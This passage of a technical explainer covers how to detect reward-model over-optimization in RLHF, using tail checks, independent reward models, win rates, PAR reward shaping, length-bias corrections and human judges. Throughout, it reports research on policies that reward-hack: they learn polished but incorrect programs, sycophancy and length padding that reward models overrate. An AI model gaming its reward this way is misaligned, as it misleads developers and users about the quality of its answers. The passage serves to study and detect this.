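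The tail excess was negative in only six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With Starling-7B, accuracy fell from the start and was 16.5 points lower at N = 32 than with no selection. The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and they more often were valid Python, defined the requested function and had documentation.

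Even on these programming tasks, the failure depended on which model wrote the responses. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on answers from Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on answers from Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model that passes a check on the reference policy's responses may therefore fail it on the trained policy's, so an evaluator should repeat the check after training.

The tail excess can also help to choose N. Gui and colleagues split each combination's prompts in half. If the excess was negative in one half, they picked the best limit on N there and tested it on the other half. For the six combinations with a negative excess, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A softer method, which samples responses with probabilities that rise with their rank, raised it by nearly the same amount.

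This check requires correct answers or human ratings, and it can't detect failures in parts of the tail that the sample doesn't reach. If a reward model fails only on the top one in 10,000 responses, the failure can change average quality under best-of-32 by at most 0.3% of the quality range. The same failure could affect most outputs under best-of-100,000, or after training that pushes the policy towards those responses.

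### Can the scores alone give a warning?

Labels are expensive, so it would be useful to detect the problem from the proxy scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the upper tail of each prompt's scores to decide how aggressively to select high-scoring responses.

They first scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. They then sort the N responses from the highest score, r₁, downwards and calculate a tail index from the top k, where k is about √N:

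κ = (1/k) · Σ log( (1 − r₍k+1₎) / (1 − rᵢ) ), with i running from 1 to k

This is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. If the top three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 and k = 2, then κ is about 1.96. If they are 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, it is about 0.16. Hsu and colleagues call a distribution with a large κ heavy-tailed, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. This is unrelated to heavy-tailed error.

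When κ is small, the method is close to the exponential tilt, with a weight of exp(r/λ), where λ acts as β. When κ is large, the weight is close to 1 + r/λ, which favours high scores only mildly. With λ = 0.1, the exponential rule makes a response that scores 1 about 148 times as likely as one that scores 0.5, while the linear rule makes it 1.8 times as likely.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of maths problems and on multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry, using three small language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, best-of-N and the exponential rule often raised the proxy score while accuracy fell. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached a higher peak accuracy than the linear rule. The pattern was similar on a set of everyday instructions,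 although there the "true" reward came from another reward model.

These results support the method as a selection rule, but we can't tell from κ whether the high scores are deserved. An easy maths problem with many correct answers can have the same κ as a hard problem on which the reward model overrates many wrong ones. The paper's analysis treats the size of the reward model's error as a separate quantity, which we can't determine from the scores. Hsu and colleagues also warn that κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses or when the scores have several peaks.

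Gui and colleagues tried the spread of the upper tail as a simpler warning that needs only scores. They compared how well different measures identified the cases in which a limit on N would clearly help, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a measure ranks a case where the limit helps above one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The tail excess and the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking responses, which both require labels, had AUCs of 0.983 and 0.972. The spread had an AUC of only 0.355, with a confidence interval that included 0.5. The limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 test cases. They couldn't test *Best-of-Tails* itself because the dataset lacked the scaled scores it needs.

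More basically, a score density can't show whether a policy improved the quality of its responses or only raised the error in their scores. Take the reference policy from the first example, with independent standard normal quality and error. Policy A adds 2 points to the quality of every response, while policy B adds 2 points to the error instead. Both have normally distributed proxy scores with mean 2 and variance 2, so their densities and quantile-difference plots are the same, but only policy A gives better answers. No statistic of the proxy scores can distinguish the two policies, however many responses the evaluator samples.

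### Scores from outside training

A second reward model can distinguish the two policies if its errors are independent of the first model's. In that case, its mean score rises by 2 points for policy A and does not change for policy B. The test loses power if the two models share errors. If the second model repeats 60% of the first model's error on every response, policy B's mean score on the second model rises by 1.2 points, and the evaluator might think most of the gain is real.

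The second reward model should therefore be trained on different preference data and, if possible, from a different base model. Developers also shouldn't use it to make any decisions during training. If they use it to choose among 50 checkpoints, they select for its errors too, much as best-of-50 sampling does, and the final comparison then needs a third reward model or human raters.

The evaluator scores the same responses with both reward models, centres the scores, and divides the gain on each reward model by that model's overall standard deviation on the reference responses. Gains of 1.5 standard deviations on the training reward model and 1.2 on the other would be reassuring, but gains of 1.5 and 0.1 would suggest that the policy had mostly learned to produce what the training reward model overrates.

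Some shortfall is normal even without exploitation. In the example with equal variances, the reference policy's top 10% of responses by proxy score have a mean score of about 2.5 and a mean quality of about 1.2. A smaller gain on the second model is therefore weak evidence of a problem. A more informative check is to sort the responses to each prompt by proxy score, divide them into ten groups and plot the second model's mean score for each group. If the second model's scores keep rising up to the top group, the proxy's highest scores still predict quality. If they level off or fall, the policy has probably been over-optimized against the proxy.

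Human judges can check this directly. For each prompt, the evaluator shows them one response from the top 10% by proxy score and one from the middle of the range, without the scores, and asks which they prefer. With 200 independent pairs, the standard error of the preference rate is about 3.5 percentage points. If judges prefer the top-scoring response only half the time, the reward model's scores no longer separate good responses from average ones among those the policy has learned to produce. The judges need time and expertise, because they too could mistake a polished program that fails its tests for a good one.

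### Are win rates safer?

Counting wins limits the damage from extreme scores, so a defender of win rates could argue that these problems are a reason to stop using scores. The policy in the KL example raised its mean score by about 10 points by giving an extremely overrated response once in 1,000 times. Its hard win rate against the reference policy, calculated from the same scores, would rise only from 50% to 50.05%. An evaluator who saw a huge gain in the mean and almost none in the win rate would know to look for outliers.

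But that protection covers only rare errors. The reward model overrates every Policy B response by 2 points, so Policy B's win rate by proxy score is 84%, although its true win rate is 50%. A habit that the reward model overrates, such as formatting every answer as a list, has this effect. Win rates from people or an independent judge are safer because they don't depend on the same reward model's scores, and the same is true of mean scores from an independent reward model.

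Sriraman and Block, who prefer win rates to expected reward, find a similar limit. They prove that best-of-N achieves an optimal win rate if N is well chosen and the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary responses the same way as the true reward. If N is too large, the win rate can still fall. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly except that it puts the worst 0.5% of responses at the top. It ranks roughly 99% of pairs correctly, and best-of-4 picks one of the bad responses only 2% of the time, but best-of-1,000 picks one 99% of the time. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

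Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, go further and train policies on a kind of win rate. Reward shaping means transforming the score before the policy learns from it. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy. This is the credit for one comparison in a soft win rate, and it can't exceed 1 however high the raw score climbs. PAR can average it over several reference responses, but one was enough in the tests.

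Fu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on raw reward scores and on several shaped versions of them. DeepSeek-V3, which played no part in the training reward, compared the resulting policies with the SFT model. The table gives results after one pass through the training data. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0 and are corrected for response length. MT-Bench scores have a maximum of 10.

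| Training reward | Win rate against SFT | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained on raw scores lost almost every comparison with the model it started from, even though its proxy score on the test prompts kept rising. Someone looking only at its score distribution would have judged the training a great success.

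Limiting the reward was not always enough. One method clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, and its policy also ended with a win rate near zero. The running average rises with the policy's scores, so the ceiling probably rose too. PAR instead measures every score against the fixed reference policy.

Fu and colleagues compared policies after equal amounts of training, not at equal divergence as Wang and colleagues did, so part of PAR's advantage may come from staying closer to the reference model. Without reward shaping, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate. PAR helped less with GRPO, which lacks the separate network PPO uses to predict rewards. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping that network stable.

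Fu and colleagues also found that the training reward model's preference probabilities matched DeepSeek-V3's win rates well until reward hacking began, which suggests that a win rate from the training reward model can be trusted until then. They suggest stopping training when the PAR reward levels off, a rule that needs no outside judge. In their runs the policy still had a high win rate at that point, but they knew this only because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the responses.

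## Bias and disagreement among reward models

A reward model can score responses wrongly even if nobody has trained a policy against it. Its training data comes from annotators who favour some styles and covers a limited range of prompts, and the model reduces several qualities to one number. If two policies differ in a feature that the reward model overrates, such as length, their score densities will differ whether or not one policy gives better answers.

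### Length, formatting and confident wording

Reward models can learn to use length as a shortcut because people often prefer longer responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that tests reward models against 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and against answers that a program can check. A baseline that always picks the longer response matched 59.8% of the human votes on hard prompts (excluding ties), better than five of the 13 reward models tested. On MBPP-Plus, a set of Python tasks, the same baseline picked the correct program over an incorrect one only 31% of the time. Length therefore gives some information about quality, but whether longer responses are better depends on the prompt.

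Formatting can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, and in three of them the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. On those three, a leading reward model of the time scored the correct response higher in only 46.6% of cases, slightly worse than guessing.

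Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of a reward model's length bias rather than assume that it favours long responses.

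All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with such an expression, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy that learned to express uncertainty could therefore receive lower scores even though its answers were more honest.

### Good answers, unfamiliar prompts and mixed qualities

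Telling two good responses apart is harder for a reward model than telling a good one from a bad one. In an example from *RM-Bench*, a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer would beat the short wrong one 50.2% of the time, and the longer wrong answer would beat the correct one 54% of the time.

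A reward model can rank answers correctly and still score equally good ones far apart. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 0.5 and "brown" 0.2. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, yet a policy that switched from "green" to "red" would gain 1.5 points without improving. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions that have several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the margin between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. The model with the best overall result scored 81.2 out of 100 on this test, and a smaller model from the same series scored 67.4.

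Reward models also make more errors on unusual requests. One part of *RewardBench 2* adds constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", which are probably rare in preference data. Given four responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint, the model with the best overall score chose correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 98.4% on a test of spotting off-topic answers. Malik and colleagues found that policies trained with PPO did much worse when the reward model had learned from a different mix of prompts. An evaluator who applies a downloaded reward model to her own prompts often has a similar mismatch.

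Even a correct ranking may not reveal which quality produced it. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short, correct answer about mitochondria that scored 1.23 and a long, incorrect one that scored −0.92. The gap could reflect accuracy, brevity or both. Huo, Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers on reward models' internal states to predict six properties, including harmlessness and correctness. The classifiers for UltraRM-13B scored 90.9% on coherence but 54.5% on harmlessness. The harmlessness classifier for another reward model also scored exactly 54.5%, which suggests that both classifiers gave every response the same label. These tests show whether a reward model's internal states contain information about a property, but not how much that information affects the score.

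A reward score that mixes several qualities can even reverse a comparison. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models from earlier alignment research and found that Beaver-7B chose the better response in 62% of harmlessness pairs but only 25% of helpfulness pairs. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so some may be wrong, but a result so far below 50% suggests a reversed preference rather than random error. On prompts like these, a more helpful policy would probably get lower scores.

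### How a bias shifts the density

The most direct way to see a bias is to compare two sets of responses that differ in one feature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) does this for agreement with a user's mistaken belief. It takes prompts that contain such a belief, generates 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the mistake, and centres the scores within each prompt. The horizontal distance between the two score densities measures how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction. On a substantial share of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher mean score.

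When a policy adopts a feature that the reward model favours, its whole score density shifts by roughly the reward that feature earns. Suppose a trained policy's responses are 100 tokens longer than the baseline's, and the reward model adds 0.004 points per token regardless of content. Length then contributes 100 × 0.004 = 0.4 points. If the centred density has shifted by 0.5 points, all other differences account for only 0.1.

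If every response grew by 100 tokens, the density would shift by 0.4 and keep its shape. If half of the responses grew by 200 tokens and the others stayed the same, the average shift from length would still be 0.4, but the density would widen or split because half of the scores would move by 0.8. If a policy learned to give short refusals, a reward model that favours length would give them low scores, which would form a lower tail even if the refusals were appropriate.

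The win rate has the same problem when reward-model scores determine the wins. If the per-prompt score gaps are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the hard win rate is 69% when the mean gap is 0.5 and 54% when it is 0.1.

### Correcting for length

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the value of 0.004 and has to estimate it. For each prompt i, let dᵢ be the policy's score minus the baseline's, and let ℓᵢ be the difference in length between the same two responses. She then fits a straight line:

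dᵢ = a + b · ℓᵢ + error

The slope b is the change in the score gap per extra token, and the intercept a is the expected gap between responses of equal length. (Each prompt's arbitrary constant cancels in dᵢ.) A least-squares line passes through the two averages, so with an average gap of 0.5, an average length difference of 100 and a slope of 0.004,

a = 0.5 − 0.004 × 100 = 0.1

This estimate is less precise than the raw average. Its standard error is

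s · √( (1 + m² / v²) / n )

where s is the standard deviation of the errors, m and v are the mean and standard deviation of the length differences, and n is the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, s = 1, m = 100 and v = 50, the standard error is 0.10, about twice that of the uncorrected gap. The raw gain of 0.5 was beyond doubt, but the corrected gain of 0.1 could easily be zero. If v is only 20, the standard error rises to 0.23. Almost every response is then much longer than its counterpart, so the regression has to extrapolate to equal lengths that hardly occur in the data.

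The same regression can include formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. An evaluator can add the difference in each count as another term. However, when features rise together, such as length and the number of paragraphs, their separate slopes are hard to estimate.

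The length-controlled win rate applies this idea to a judge's verdicts. A verdict is a win or a loss, so the regression predicts the log-odds of a win:

log( P(win) / P(loss) ) = a + b · (length difference)

Setting the length difference to zero gives a corrected win rate of σ(a). If the log-odds of a win are 0.8 at the policy's usual length and length accounts for 0.6 of that, the correction lowers the win rate from 69% to 55%. AlpacaEval's version also adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction and limits the effect of very large length differences. Chatbot Arena's style control makes a similar adjustment to human votes and also accounts for formatting.

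### When longer answers really are better

The slope b measures how reward scores vary with response length, but it doesn't separate length bias from better content. Suppose one model's responses average 100 tokens longer and score 0.5 points higher, and b is 0.004 points per token. Suppose also that the extra tokens contain useful worked steps, so 0.003 of the slope reflects better content and only 0.001 is bias. The correction subtracts 0.4 points when it should subtract 0.1, so it gives a gain of 0.1 instead of the true 0.4. Using more prompts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

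Using a single slope for all prompts causes further errors. In PPE, the longer response was preferred more often on hard chat prompts, but the longer program was usually wrong on MBPP-Plus. An evaluator with both kinds of prompt should fit a separate slope for each.

Controlled rewriting can separate length bias from the effect of content. The evaluator asks a language model to lengthen some of the baseline's responses without adding information, scores both versions, and divides the average change in score by the average change in length. The padded maths answers of Fein and colleagues, for example, are suitable data. If padding adds 0.001 points per token, only about 0.1 of the 0.4 points is bias. But readers may dislike padding, so part of any drop in score may be deserved. Human judges can check this by comparing some of the original and padded responses.

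Length can also distort scores differently after training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that the measured slope between length and score depends on both the reward model and the set of responses, so a slope fitted on one set may be wrong for another. They trained a small Llama model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

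Correcting one bias in a reward model can shift training pressure to another overrated feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The evaluator has to sample from the policy that the correction produces. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to establish success. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

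Adjusting the scores after training doesn't change any responses, but choosing a checkpoint by its length-corrected score calls for the same checks.

### Ranking the same policies

Reward models with different biases can rank the same language models differently. The PPE votes cover 20 language models. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the benchmark's web page by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports how often each scorer agrees with individual votes and how well its ranking of the 20 models matches the ranking from the votes. The table gives a selection of these results for hard prompts. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so Kendall's τ converts directly into the number of pairs in the wrong order.

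| Scorer | Agreement with votes | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge) | 65.7% | 0.91 | 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 15 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 17 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.57 | 41 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 57.2% | 0.37 | 60 |
| Longer response wins | 59.8% | 0.29 | 67 |

The Skywork model disagrees with the human ranking on 15 pairs and the smaller InternLM2 model on 60, so the two reward models must disagree with each other on at least 45 pairs, nearly a quarter of the total. A paper that used one of them to show an improvement could have reached the opposite conclusion with the other.

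The Skywork model agrees with individual votes less often than any other reward model, yet it ranks the policies best. This is possible because a good ranking requires only the right overall winner for each pair of policies. A scorer that always chose the response from the better policy would have a τ of 1, but it would agree with individual votes only as often as the better policy won, which might be 60% of the time.

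A reward model might rank policies by recognising how strong models write. Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower scores according to how closely a response resembles a given language model's style. This sensitivity to style could help to rank 20 models from different companies but be useless for comparing two checkpoints of the same policy, which write alike. An evaluator should therefore test a reward model on policies that are as similar to each other as the ones she wants to compare.

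### Benchmark accuracy and the policies that result

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark results predict how people rate a policy trained with it. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the responses with each of nine reward models, then labelled the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and another, at a randomly chosen rank, as rejected. They trained one policy with DPO on each reward model's labels. Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies and three unmodified models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

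The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest Arena score of the nine, 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On Arena's scale, that lead means a win rate of about 55% against the starting model. Four policies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training with those reward models did not visibly improve them. One of the four was trained with the Skywork model, which ranks policies so well. The reward model's size did not reliably predict the policy's score either. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 1204, and the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

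Agreement with individual human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The ability to rank policies had a correlation near zero, and results on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively. A reward model's performance on its weakest category of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, perhaps because training exploits whatever the model handles worst.

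These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine policies. The usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics, which tends to inflate the highest correlation. The experiment also concerns choosing a reward model for training. The ranking measure is more relevant for comparing finished policies, as the web page also suggests.

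Later work suggests that accuracy benchmarks are more reliable for predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several responses than how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between average benchmark score and average task performance. They also trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, as long as they came from the same line of models as the policy. Reward models from a different line often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Other benchmarks had the same weakness in these experiments, although *RM-Bench* and Huo and colleagues each report strong correlations with PPO results in their own tests. Malik and colleagues measured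 task performance, not human votes, so their results don't replicate the Arena experiment.

### Why agreement within a family is weak evidence

An evaluator might hope to solve the problem by averaging several reward models. That works only if their errors differ. If each of k models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ) / k )

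Averaging five reward models cuts the typical error by 55% if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 8% if ρ = 0.8. At that correlation, no number of models could cut the error by more than 11%. An increase in the scores from five related reward models may therefore provide little more evidence of improvement than an increase in the score from one.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better. Both kinds reduced reward hacking compared with a single reward model, but neither eliminated it, because the members shared some errors and policies exploited them.

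Reward models often share errors because they were trained on the same labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences from Gemma, a language model instructed to follow a written constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Other reward models trained on Gemma's labels would probably learn the same preference, and their agreement would make sycophancy look like a sign of quality. An evaluator who wants independent scorers should therefore also check which language model labelled each scorer's training data.

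### A reward model, a judge or people

The table compares three ways to score the same evaluation.

| | Reward model | Language-model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: one score per response | Higher: one call per pair, or two to balance the order | Highest, especially for experts |
| Resolution | Fine, but small gaps may mean nothing | Win, tie or loss, or a few grades | One choice per vote, so small differences need many votes |
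| Known biases | Length in either direction, formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user | Order of the responses, length, preference for its own responses | Style and length, and errors that a non-expert can't detect |
| Magnitudes | Yes, as log-odds of preference if Bradley-Terry holds | Coarse ones, from grades or probabilities | Only from ratings, prices or repeated votes |

The gap in compute between reward models and pairwise judges grows with the number of responses. Comparing 32 responses from each of two policies on one prompt takes 64 reward-model scores, but 1,024 judge comparisons if every response from one policy is compared with every response from the other. This makes reward models the practical choice for estimating a whole distribution.

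A judge that explains its verdict gives more information than a single score, but the explanation may be unsound. When there are only two options, a judge can easily pick the right one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. Among verdicts that matched the human choice, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. These rates are uncertain because another language model decided which critiques were flawed, and the researchers checked that method on only 49 examples.

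Human votes are the most direct evidence of what people prefer, but *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) notes that pairs with nearly equal rewards are the most ambiguous. The 12,190 votes in the Arena experiment left each policy's score uncertain by about 10 points, or 1.4 percentage points of win rate against an equal opponent. One sensible approach is to score every response with a reward model, use a judge on a large sample of pairs, and ask people about a smaller random sample.

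### Disagreements that should stop a claim

Reward models will disagree about many individual responses, but most of these disagreements don't undermine a claim that a policy has improved. If the policy gains 0.5 standard deviations under one reward model and 0.2 under an unrelated one, the evaluator can still claim an improvement but shouldn't put a number on it.

A researcher who claims that her model improves on a baseline should withdraw the claim if people judge a random sample of the same prompts and the confidence interval for her model's win rate lies entirely below 50%. If two unrelated reward models show score differences with opposite signs, and both intervals exclude zero, she should make no claim until people have judged a random sample. Judging only the prompts on which the reward models conflict isn't enough, because they aren't representative of the rest, but she can read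 them separately to find the cause of the conflict.

If a gain vanishes after the length correction, the evaluator cannot yet claim that the policy improved. The correction may have removed a real improvement, so the next step is to show people pairs of responses in which the policy's response is longer and scores higher. If they prefer the longer response and can point to useful content in it, the evaluator can claim an improvement. If they have no preference, the evaluator has shown only that the policy writes longer responses.

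A direct test of the claimed quality takes priority over any general score. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the policy with the length penalty gave fewer correct answers to factual questions, so no rise in its reward score could support a claim that it had become more accurate. A developer who claims that a policy gives fewer dangerous answers should drop that claim if a safety test or human review shows more of them, even if the lower tail of the score density has shrunk.
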